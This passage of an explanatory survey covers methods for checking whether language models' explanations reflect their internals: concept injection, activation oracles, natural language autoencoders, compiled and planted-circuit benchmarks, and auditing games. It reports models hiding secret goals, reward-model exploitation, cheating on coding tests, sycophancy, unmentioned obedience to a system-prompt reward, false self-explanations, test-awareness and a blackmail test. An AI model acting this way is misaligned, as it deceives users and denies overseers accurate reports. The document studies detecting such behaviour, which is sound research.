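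Errors in the other direction are possible too. On the two-step questions, NeuroFaith checks only whether a concept is present, which doesn't show that the model uses it. Bhan and colleagues argue that finding the linking concept is strong evidence of use in this case, because a model needs it to answer unless it takes a shortcut. But if shortcuts are as common as they suggest, a model could identify Bergman and still reach Sweden without using that concept. The version that erases concepts doesn't have this problem, but erasing a concept can also remove whatever else tends to occur with it.

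Bhan and colleagues checked some of the other choices in their method. Replacing the model that extracts concepts gave results that correlated at about 90% with the originals, and changing how much of the network they examined made a difference of about 10%. They also trained a probe to recognise explanations with low scores, and pushed the model's activations in the direction associated with high ones. This turned 9% to 11% of unfaithful explanations into faithful ones, but they judged faithfulness with the same scoring method, so any errors in the interpreter would carry over to this result.

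NeuroFaith also doesn't penalize omissions. GPT-3.5's explanations for choosing a nurse would have scored 100% if every reason they cited had mattered inside the network, even though they left out gender.

### Access to the weights

All these methods require access to a model's activations, and attribution graphs also require a substitute model that takes a lot of compute to train. A hospital that rents a closed model can run the gender swap itself, but it would have to rely on the developer to run any of the methods in this section.

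Researchers can do more with open models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that builds attribution graphs for popular models with downloadable weights. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the graphs, has published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind. Some newer methods also don't require building a substitute model. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* presents a method that extracts a circuit from a single forward pass. It also identifies the signals that cause each attention head to attend where it does, which are missing from attribution graphs. The method still requires access to the model's internals, so it doesn't help the hospital.

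## The case for letting models report on their own internal states

A hospital that can't see inside a closed model can still ask it why it preferred one nurse to another. The model may have information that readers of the conversation lack, because when writing its explanation it can use the activations that led to its answer.

Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that explanations draw on such information. They argue, citing Sarkar (2024), that a model produces explanations by the same process as answers, without access to how that process works. They add that asking for an explanation may change the decision being explained. Claude's false account of how it added 36 and 59 is what we would expect if they are right.

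Researchers can test whether a model reports its internal states accurately by putting it into a known state, asking about it, and comparing the report with what they did. Some ask the model itself, and others ask a copy they have trained to read its activations. Conversation alone isn't enough evidence, because a model can imitate the way people describe their thoughts without examining its own states.

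### Noticing an injected concept

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for calling a report introspective. The report must be accurate. It must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report. The model must not have inferred its state from its own earlier output. The model must also register the state internally before describing it, which excludes a model that begins "I am thinking about" and then outputs whichever word is most active.

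Lindsey tested Claude models with a method called concept injection, which adds a known concept to a model's activations:

1. Record the model's activations just before it responds to "Tell me about bread", and subtract its average activations for the same request about other words. The difference is a list of numbers that stands for "bread".
2. Tell the model that researchers may inject thoughts into its network, and ask whether it detects one and what the thought is about.
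3. Add the list for "bread", at a chosen strength, to the running total at one layer while the model responds.

A trial counted as a success only if the model coherently reported an injected thought and named the right concept, in that order. The order matters because injecting "bread" makes a model more likely to write about bread, and it could then infer the injection from its own text. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. None of the commercial Claude models reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection. (The first version of the paper appeared in October 2025, so these are not current models.)

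Lindsey tested whether injecting a concept simply makes a model more likely to say yes. With the same concepts injected, the model did not say yes more often to unrelated questions that it normally answered with no. Another version tested whether the model claims to detect a thought because that lets it mention the injected concept. Lindsey asked it to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, and Opus 4.1 still detected 18% of injections.

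Trials usually failed. In one, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied any injected thought, then mentioned that the ocean remained calm. Very strong injections made models incoherent. Even in successful trials, Lindsey could verify only that the model had detected the injection and named the concept. Opus 4.1 may have been embellishing when it described an injected thought as "overly intense". Lindsey also had only indirect evidence for the fourth condition: saying whether there is an unusual thought takes a step beyond saying the active word.

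Other experiments suggest that models can detect more than they normally report. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), removing the directions in a model's activations associated with refusing requests raised its detection of injected concepts from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues injected concepts into the earlier context of Qwen-32B, an open model. The model almost always denied the injections at first, but its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9% after it read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

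Identifying the concept was harder. Qwen's answers supplied 1.05 bits of information, while perfect identification would supply 3.17 bits if all nine concepts were equally common.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found signs of the injection inside Qwen when it denied that there had been one. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to its intermediate activations at earlier layers. The signal was clear in those layers and weakened in the last few. A denial is therefore poor evidence that a model has no access to a state. The result also means that a developer could use training or prompting to change what a model reports without changing the state itself.

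### Whether the model meant to say it

Lindsey also tested whether models consult their earlier activations when nobody has told them about injections. Lindsey asked the model to read a sentence and say what word came to mind, but filled in its response with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When Lindsey asked whether it had meant to say that, Opus 4.1 usually called it an accident.

When Lindsey injected "bread" while the model read the sentence, the model called the word an accident less often. Injecting a different word had less effect, and injecting "bread" after the response did not reduce how often the model called it an accident. The conversation was the same in every case, so the model must have used something other than the text, most likely its earlier activations. This is evidence against the claim that models have no access to the process behind their answers.

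However, when Opus 4.1 accepted "bread" as its own, it also made up a reason for having thought of the word. Its answer reflected its activations, but the reason was false because the real cause was the injection. Noticing a state is therefore not enough when a person asks why a model chose one nurse over another, because that person wants to know the cause.

The ability also seems to be narrow. Opus 4.1 was most sensitive to injections about two-thirds of the way through its layers when it reported thoughts, but slightly past halfway when it judged whether it had meant a word. Lindsey's simplest explanation is that models have separate mechanisms, each useful for a particular kind of report, and no general view of their own processing.

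### Reporting preferences and predicting choices

Injections create states that never occur in normal use. According to Lindsey's summary of their work, Plunkett and colleagues (2025) instead gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini preferences by training them to make decisions using randomly generated weights for different attributes. In an invented example, a model choosing a flat might count rent three times as much as floor space. Because the weights are random, a model can't guess them from what people usually want. The models reported their weights accurately without seeing their own choices, and training them to report weights improved their accuracy.

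This is closer to what the hospital wants to know, which is how much gender counts. But such a weight describes how a model tends to decide, and a model could report it accurately without access to how it made any particular decision. A model's self-reports can also come from a mechanism separate from the process they describe. Lindsey cites earlier evidence that Claude's mechanism for judging whether it has heard of something is separate from the mechanisms that retrieve facts about it.

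Binder and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and other models to predict the same behaviour. The models predicted their own behaviour better than the other models did, and Binder and colleagues concluded that the models had privileged access to their own workings.

Song and colleagues replied that a model predicts another model better the more alike they are, and that every model is most like itself. They found no advantage to self-prediction beyond this similarity. If a near-copy of GPT-4o could predict GPT-4o's choices as well as GPT-4o could, the advantage would come from similarity, and GPT-4o would not need to examine itself. The same doubt applies to the small advantage that models' own explanations had in Normalized Simulatability Gain. Lindsey thinks models do predict themselves better, because the predictor and the predicted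 model have the same learned concepts, but that this doesn't show awareness of their own processing.

Researchers can also train models to describe their internals. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a study from the same year in which Li and colleagues trained models to explain what individual features represent and what effect activation patching would have. Researchers can check the answers about patching by carrying out the patch. Models explained their own computations better than a different model did. Song and colleagues' objection might apply here too, because a different model's internal representations are less similar to the ones being explained.

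### Activation Oracles

A model's own report depends on what its developers trained it to say. An activation verbalizer, a separate model trained to turn another model's activations into text, may avoid that problem. Karvonen and colleagues' version, the Activation Oracle, is a copy of the model they want to study, trained further to accept activations as part of a prompt.

Suppose they want to know whether a film review is positive. They run the original model on the review and save activations from one layer, perhaps layer 18. The oracle's prompt then contains the layer number, a row of question marks as placeholders, and the question "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, they add one saved activation vector (the list of numbers from one position) to the oracle's own running total:

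$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Here $h$ is the oracle's running total at the placeholder, $v$ is the saved vector, and the double bars mean length. The formula rescales $v$ to the length of $h$, so the oracle can handle activations of very different sizes. The oracle never receives the review itself.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracle on about a million examples of three kinds. Some are questions about instructions the original model had received, such as to talk like a pirate. Others are yes-or-no questions about a text. The rest require the oracle to predict the words just before or after the ones whose activations it receives, which is useful because any text can supply the answers. For an 8-billion-weight model, training took only ten hours on one high-end chip.

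They then tested oracles on models that other researchers had trained to conceal something. In one test, a model gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examined the model's internals. In another test, the model followed coded instructions without revealing them, and the oracle scored 59% and the earlier method 52%.

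An oracle that is right 21% of the time is useful for suggesting possibilities, but a single answer from it isn't reliable. Karvonen and colleagues warn that it often gives wrong answers and doesn't indicate when an answer is uncertain. It also doesn't show how it reached its answer, so using it replaces one opaque model with another, though the second is easier to question.

### Natural Language Autoencoders

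Oracles learn from questions whose answers researchers already know, which limits what they can practise on. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that needs no such answers. As Anthropic explains in its summary of the work, nobody can check a description of an activation directly. The method instead tests whether the description contains enough information to rebuild the activation:

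1. Take the activation vector $h$ at one position and one layer of the model under study.
2. Give $h$ to the activation verbalizer, $V$, a copy of that model, which writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. Give only the description to a second module, the reconstructor $R$. This is another copy, cut off at the layer that $h$ came from, and it outputs a vector of its own.
4. Measure how far the rebuilt vector is from the original, and train both modules to reduce the error.

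The quantity that training minimises is the average squared distance:

$$\text{error} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to predict $h$ from the description. The verbalizer learns by trial and error. It writes several descriptions of the same vector, and training makes the ones that led to smaller reconstruction errors more likely.

To report progress, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare the error with that of always guessing the average vector, $\bar{h}$:

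$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{error}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

For example, if guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor gives an error of 0.15, the score is 0.70. The finished systems for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The verbalizer needs initial training because a plain copy of the model writes nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages of text and write down what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They first trained both modules on these summaries, which brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. The summaries are guesses, so this stage may have taught the verbalizer some of Opus 4.5's assumptions about how models think.

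One example is a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, before Claude Opus 4.6 had written any of the next, the verbalizer's description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. Claude's second line then ended with "rabbit".

### Why a low error doesn't make the text true

The two modules could reach a low error with text that means nothing to a reader, if the reconstructor learned to decode it. Something like this happened in early runs without the summaries, when some descriptions became garbled while the score kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the finished systems for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

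A description with an ordinary meaning can still be false. When Opus 4.6 processed a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer's description said that the passage named the source *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, but the passage did not name it. Such a mistake may help the reconstructor, because the title still points to Korean history. Deleting false claims related to the passage made the rebuilt vector less accurate than deleting unrelated false claims did, though deleting true claims reduced accuracy the most. During training, the reconstruction error fell, but the rate of false claims stayed about the same.

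Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about specific details, and that claims repeated at several nearby positions were more likely to be true. They recommend reading the descriptions with this in mind. But they could establish these patterns only for claims about the passage, which anyone can check by reading it. They may not hold for the most important claims, which are about what the model was doing with the passage.

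They looked for independent evidence for those claims. For the couplet, they edited the description, changing the rabbit to a mouse and adjusting related words. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two resulting vectors to Claude's activations at the end of the first line. When the added vector was strong enough, Claude stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention worked cleanly only about half the time, and it might only have made the word "mouse" more likely.

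A second intervention avoids that problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt (the developer's instructions) offered a reward for even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Replacing "reward" with "penalty" in the descriptions and adding the resulting difference to the model's activations made it give odd numbers much more often, even though the edit didn't insert an odd number for it to repeat. The behaviour was fragile, though, and did not recur when the prompt was run through Anthropic's public interface.

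Evidence also came from other methods. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it had fixed on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led researchers to search the training data, where they found English translations of foreign prompts paired with untranslated answers. In another case, Claude gave the correct answer to a sum, 491, even though a rigged tool had returned 492. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 beforehand, and an attribution graph supported this.

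They also examined whether Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested. They sampled 50 positions from each response and counted the response as suspicious if the description of any position showed suspicion. Only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions did, and both were conversations about designing tests. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 sets of test prompts, including 7 on which the model never mentioned a test in its text. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged.

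These results support using the descriptions to compare situations, but not to measure how strongly a model suspects it is being tested. On a test of whether Claude would resort to blackmail, the verbalizer's descriptions showed less suspicion than Claude's own writing did, apparently because few of the 50 positions examined fell in the relevant passage. The method also takes a lot of compute, since it generates up to 500 tokens of description for each position. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles take less, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the wording of a question such as "Does the model think the user is Russian?" can help an oracle guess the answer, while their verbalizer gets no such hint.

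### Whether the reader invents its answer

An activation verbalizer is a language model with its own knowledge. Suppose it receives another model's activations from a text about the United States and correctly answers that the currency is the dollar. It may have found "dollar" in the activations. Or it may have recovered only the words "United States", which researchers call text inversion, and supplied "dollar" from its own knowledge. In the second case, the answer shows only what text the other model was processing.

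Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025). They are a different team from the one that trained models to explain their own computations. They trained an activation verbalizer using the method that Activation Oracles build on, and compared it with an ordinary copy of Llama that saw only the original text and the question. They also trained another model to reconstruct the text from the activations, and gave the ordinary copy that reconstruction in place of the original text.

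| Question | Verbalizer with activations | Llama with the text | Llama with reconstructed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 79% | 82% | 82% |
| Food's country of origin | 45% | 58% | 59% |
| Athlete's position | 66% | 59% | 58% |
| Athlete's sport | 84% | 76% | 76% |
| Product's company | 67% | 67% | 68% |
| Star's constellation | 41% | 43% | 42% |

All three columns average 64%. Researchers had cited accuracy on questions like these as evidence that verbalizers work, but a model with no access to activations does just as well. The verbalizer may still have used some of what Llama had computed, and its higher scores for athletes might be a sign that it did.

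A more demanding control gives the two models different knowledge. Li and colleagues found that the verbalizer made up answers from its own knowledge when it had information that the other model lacked. This is the most worrying result for anyone using a verbalizer to find out what another model believes, because the invented answers would look the same as real ones.

Karvonen and colleagues ran the opposite test, using facts that only the model under study had been trained on. They trained models on biographies of 100 fictional people, which included each person's favourite food and board game. They gave a trained model the prompt "My name is Maria Silva", passed its activations to an oracle, and asked the oracle for Maria's favourite food. The answer was not in the prompt, and the oracle had been trained to interpret activations from a version of the model that was not trained on the biographies.

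For open models, the oracles were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for a copy without the oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. So oracles can extract some knowledge that they could not have supplied themselves. But they miss most of it, since the trained models answered over 80% of such questions correctly when asked directly. Some of the misses may occur because the facts are not clearly present in the activations until the model is asked about them.

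*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still lists text inversion as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate. Its remedies include better conversational training data, activations from several layers at once, and text that the model under study wrote. According to the paper, the largest improvements will likely come from improving the task in which oracles predict nearby words.

Natural Language Autoencoders face the same objection. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions reveal facts such as a user's gender or occupation, but they acknowledge that a model given the full prompt would probably do well on all of these tests. They think their verbalizer is less able to draw extra inferences because it receives one activation vector instead of the whole text, though they can't rule out that it draws some.

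The best control in the verbalizer experiments changes the activations but not the prompt. Adding a direction associated with being tested to Opus 4.6's activations raised the share of responses whose descriptions mentioned a test, and subtracting it lowered the share. A verbalizer that only reconstructed the prompt would not have produced these changes, so the descriptions depend on the activations, though any particular sentence in them may still be invented.

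### Concepts a model is poised to say

Another way to rule out invention is to avoid using a trained reader. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses a fixed calculation, the Jacobian lens, to find the words that an activation makes a model more likely to produce, immediately or later in the text.

The calculation measures how a small change to the running total at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ would alter the running total at the last layer, $L$, at the same position or a later one, $t'$. It then averages these effects over many positions and a thousand prompts:

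$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The average matters because a single prompt would mix the model's general tendency to say a word with the particular use it is making of the concept at that moment. The result is one matrix per layer, and the model's own final step turns its output into a ranking of words:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \operatorname{softmax}(W_U \operatorname{LN}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

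For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unspoken step like this, swaps produced the answer that fit the new concept 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in Haiku 4.5. The lens therefore identifies concepts that the model reasons with, as well as ones it might mention.

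The same directions control what a model reports about itself. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, the lens showed "soccer" just before the model gave that answer. Swapping "soccer" for "rugby" made the model report rugby. The researchers also split the activation pattern for each concept into a part made up of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the pattern's variance, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 5%.

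A model's reports can miss what drives its behaviour. Researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped its internal direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish. Its report came from a real internal state that also guided some of its reasoning, but that state did not determine the language it wrote in.

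This may help explain Claude's mistake about addition. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. A model might be able to report intermediate results like these but not the method that produced each one, so it might describe the method taught in school instead. Nobody has tested this explanation on the sum of 36 and 59.

Unless researchers extend it, the lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single token. It also doesn't show how the concepts are related, so a reader who sees "spider", "legs" and "eight" has to work out the connection. The researchers don't claim that a developer could detect every harmful plan by watching these words, because a behaviour that training had made automatic might bypass them, as writing in Spanish did.

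## The case for building models whose mechanism is known

Some of the best evidence about models' self-reports exists because researchers planted the answer. Lindsey chose which concept to inject into Claude and could therefore check Claude's reports. Karvonen and colleagues could check their oracle's reports because they had trained the model on an invented biography of Maria Silva.

Some researchers would test explanation methods mainly on artificial models built to work in a known way. They argue that if nobody can find out how a natural model (one trained in the ordinary way) reached its answer, we should run the methods on these artificial models instead and count the mistakes. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compares the usual approach to inventing a microscope lens without ever pointing it at a familiar shape.

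How much the makers of an artificial model know about it varies. They know what every weight does in a compiled network, but when they train a chatbot to hide a habit, they know what the habit is and not how the weights produce it.

### A program compiled into weights

Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, with no training. The programs are in RASP, a language designed to describe what transformers compute. This one works out, at each position in a text, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x:

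```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks each x with a 1 and everything else with a 0. For each position, the second line selects that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the marks over the selected positions.

| Input | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

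The compiler turns the first line into a feed-forward block and the other two into an attention head. The network's running total has 14 numbers at each position. Twelve describe the input, including the token and its position, and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. The feed-forward block fills in `is_x`. The attention head then averages `is_x` over the current position and every earlier one, with equal weights, and writes the result into `frac_prevs`. At the letter c, for instance, it gives a weight of one third to each of x, a and c, and writes 1/3. The network also has two blocks that do nothing, because every layer must contain both an attention block and a feed-forward block.

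An explanation of this network is either right or wrong. A method that searches for circuits should return the one working feed-forward block and the one working attention head. If it also returns an idle block, its answer is wrong.

The example also shows how a probe could mislead. A probe trained to recognise x would succeed before the feed-forward block had run, because the running total already contains the token itself. In a natural model, a researcher might conclude that the network had already computed `is_x`, whereas here we know that it had not.

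But compiled networks look very different from trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, point out that most of a compiled network's weights and activations are zero. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), compiled networks use only all-or-nothing attention and contain only the components the program needs. Each variable also has its own slot in the running total, so a researcher can nearly read the program off the activations.

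Lindner and colleagues tried to make their networks more realistic by training them to compress the running total into fewer numbers. The network that counts x's worked about as well with 6 numbers as with 14. A network that sorts lists also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its layers no longer produced the same outputs as the original's (average cosine similarity was about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match). The original stored each item's target position by switching on one of several slots, while the compressed version seemed to store it as a single number. The program therefore no longer described the network exactly.

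### A network trained to follow a known circuit

Gupta and colleagues wanted networks with ordinary-looking weights and a known circuit. They started from interchange interventions, which swap in activations from another input and check whether the network's output changes as an algorithm predicts. Geiger and colleagues had already turned that check into a training method, interchange intervention training. It minimises

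$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{interchange}} = \sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\big(A_{a \leftarrow s}(b),\, N_{L \leftarrow s}(b)\big)$$

As before, $A_{a \leftarrow s}(b)$ and $N_{L \leftarrow s}(b)$ are the algorithm's and the network's outputs on input $b$ after a swap from input $s$. The loss falls as the two outputs become more alike.

This training leaves a gap, because it never changes the parts of the network that have no role in the algorithm. Suppose the algorithm is $3x + 2$, and the network has three units and this output:

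$$y = h_1 + h_2 - h_3, \qquad h_1 = 3x + 2, \quad h_2 = h_3 = x$$

Only the first unit should affect the output. On an input of 1, the output is 5 + 1 − 1 = 5. If we replace the first unit's value with 14, its value for an input of 4, the output becomes 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, as it should under the algorithm. But if we replace the second unit's value with 4, its value for the same input, the output becomes 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 instead of staying at 5.

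Gupta and colleagues' version, Strict Interchange Intervention Training, adds a loss for such cases:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{strict}} = \sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\, N_{U \leftarrow s}(b)\big)$$

Here $U$ is a part of the network outside the intended circuit, and $y_b$ is the correct output for $b$. The loss penalises the network whenever changing $U$ makes its output wrong. A third loss, as in ordinary training, compares the network's output with the correct one without any intervention.

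The resulting collection, InterpBench, has 86 small transformers. Of these, 85 follow compiled programs, and one follows a simplified version of the circuit for sentences about John and Mary. Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 main models until they passed every swap in a validation set, both inside and outside the circuit. Without the strict loss, parts outside the circuit often affected the output.

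Even these circuits can be disputed. The strict loss allows a part outside the circuit to contribute a constant amount, since swapping a constant for itself changes nothing. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with zeros instead, some parts outside the circuit did affect the output. They concede that the circuits may not be "entirely true", but add that many researchers consider replacing activations with zeros an unreliable test.

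They then ran five circuit-finding methods on the 16 models and scored how well each one separated the true connections from the rest. ACDC, which intervenes on connections to see which ones matter, did best overall, but it was statistically tied with a version of edge attribution patching that averages gradients over several steps. (A gradient measures how much the output would respond to a small change.) Edgewise subnetwork probing, which learns which connections to keep, was a close third. The original form of subnetwork probing, which selects whole components, and edge attribution patching without the averaging both did clearly worse than ACDC.

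An earlier comparison, which relied largely on circuits worked out by hand, had found little difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing. Testing on known circuits therefore seems to have settled a question that the earlier comparison left open. But Gupta and colleagues also found that their models had very small gradients, perhaps because they had trained the models to perfection. That would put some gradient-based methods at a disadvantage they might not have on natural models.

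### Clues planted in training data

Researchers can also train a network in the ordinary way but control one thing that it learns. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, used this approach to test explanations that mark the most important words. They added about 20% more examples to sets of film reviews and online comments, each a copy of a real text with invented tokens that determined its label. In the simplest version, "#0" meant that the label was 0 and "#1" that it was 1, regardless of the rest of the text. In another version, both tokens were present and the label depended on which came first. In a third, the token determined the label only if another special token was also present.

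They checked that the models had learned these rules. On test examples that all contained the planted tokens, the models were right at least 99.7% of the time. Models trained only on the original data got 50%, which is chance, so nothing else in those examples could have revealed the label. An explanation of the trained models' answers should therefore rank the planted tokens first.

The table gives the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top, as a range over three datasets and three rules. BERT is a transformer, and the LSTM is an older kind of network that processes text one word at a time.

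| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, by length | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Gradient, by average | 0.34–0.46 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

The first two methods calculate the same list of numbers for each word. They differ only in whether they take the list's length as a vector or its average, in which positive and negative values can cancel out. On BERT, the method using length found nearly every planted token, while the one using the average missed most of them. The best method for BERT was unreliable on the LSTM, so a result from one kind of network may not hold for another.

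Bastings and colleagues know which tokens determine the label but not how the network processes them. For the rule about order, they count both tokens as equally important, although they note that the first one reveals the label. On the LSTM, gradient length scored about 0.5 on rules with two tokens, the score a method would get if it found one token of each pair. The method may have missed the other token, or the network may have relied mostly on one.

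### Answers that must come from the passage

Another approach controls the input instead of the training. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) tests models on passages that contradict what the models have learned. In one example, the question is where the Welsh football club Newport County has its headquarters. The model would answer "Newport" from memory, but the passage places the club in Ankara. If the model answers "Ankara", it must have used the passage, and a good explanation should mark that word. If a second passage places the club in Calgary, the answer also shows which passage the model used.

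They tested four methods on five open models with up to 7 billion weights. Their own method, MechLight, did best overall. It finds the attention head that most favours the model's answer over a rival answer and marks the words that this head attended to. With one contradictory passage, MechLight and integrated gradients usually ranked the answer word among the top few. The median score was 0.345 for MechLight and 0.310 for integrated gradients, on a scale where ranking the answer word first scores 1, second ½, third ⅓, and so on.

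Integrated gradients did much worse at showing whether the model had used the passage at all. Its marks removed only about 9% of the uncertainty about whether an answer came from the passage or from memory, compared with about 16.5% for MechLight's marks and 19.8% for those of a method that masks one word at a time. An explanation method can therefore be fairly good at pointing to a word without showing a user whether the model read the document.

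All four methods also had trouble with long passages. When there were two passages, masking and integrated gradients tended to favour the later one, and the attention-based methods favoured the earlier one, even after the researchers swapped the order. Sun and colleagues can't tell how much of this comes from the methods and how much from the models, which may give more weight to some positions, because they know which passage supplied the answer but not everything that affected how the model processed it.

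### Habits hidden from an investigator

A hospital might want to know whether its model has a bias that nobody has thought of. Researchers test an investigator's ability to find such things with an auditing game, in which they train a model to have a secret goal or habit and don't tell the investigator what it is.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a game that Marks and colleagues ran that year. One team trained a model to exploit known flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and also trained it not to reveal this goal. Four other teams then investigated the model with behavioural tests, interpretability tools and searches of its training data. Three of them found the goal, and the team that failed was the only one without access to the training data. The game therefore showed that a thorough investigation could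 find a hidden goal, but it was weaker evidence that interpretability tools could do so by themselves.

People can't play such a game again once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses an AI agent as the investigator and 56 models as its targets. Each target is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to have one of 14 habits, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some versions learned the habit from conversations that demonstrated it, and others from 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the model had shown it. Because the models often confessed when asked, the researchers also trained them not to, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

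The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target model, and in most runs it had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses about the target's habit, and another model judged whether any of them described it. Each combination of tool and target had 16 runs.

| Extra tool | Habit found |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
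| Writing the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Pushing activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools do not need access to activations. Without the helper model, which wrote a varied set of prompts, they were no better than ordinary chat.

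Tools that use the model's activations helped in some cases. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation only when a user brought up specific legislation. The agent found this habit in 1 of 16 runs by chatting with the model, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into features that are easier to label, and in 14 with an Activation Oracle. It succeeded in 15 runs with each of two prompting tools. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and none of the activation tools helped the agent find this. But when the agent had the model write the user's next message, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent worked out the habit in nearly every run.

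A tool can have a low success rate without giving false information. For a model that cheated on programming tasks by writing code to fit the tests, the sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a gap between tool and agent. AuditBench therefore measures how useful an explanation is to one particular investigator, and a better investigator might get more from the same explanation.

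The answer key also lists only the planted habits. Llama already had others before the planting, and an agent that found one of those might get no credit for it.

### Ranking methods on natural models

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark takes a different approach. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compare methods mostly on four natural models, the largest of which is Llama 3.1 8B. Since nobody knows the true circuits in these models, they score a circuit by how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour:

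$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the gap between the model's scores for the correct answer and for the answer that would be correct for an altered prompt. They measure it for the circuit alone ($C$), the full network ($N$) and a network with every part overwritten ($\varnothing$). A circuit scores 1 if it reproduces the full network's gap exactly. Because a larger circuit can more easily reproduce the full network, they test each method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them, and combine the scores' distances from 1 into a single number.

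Like the earlier scores for circuits, this is only a proxy for the truth. But Mueller and colleagues also trained one model in the style of InterpBench, with a known circuit for the sentences about John and Mary, so we can compare the two standards on the same task.

| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2, distance from full model (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.44 | 0.75 |
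| Patching each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Gradient estimate of patching | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| The same, averaged over several steps | 0.81 | 0.03 |
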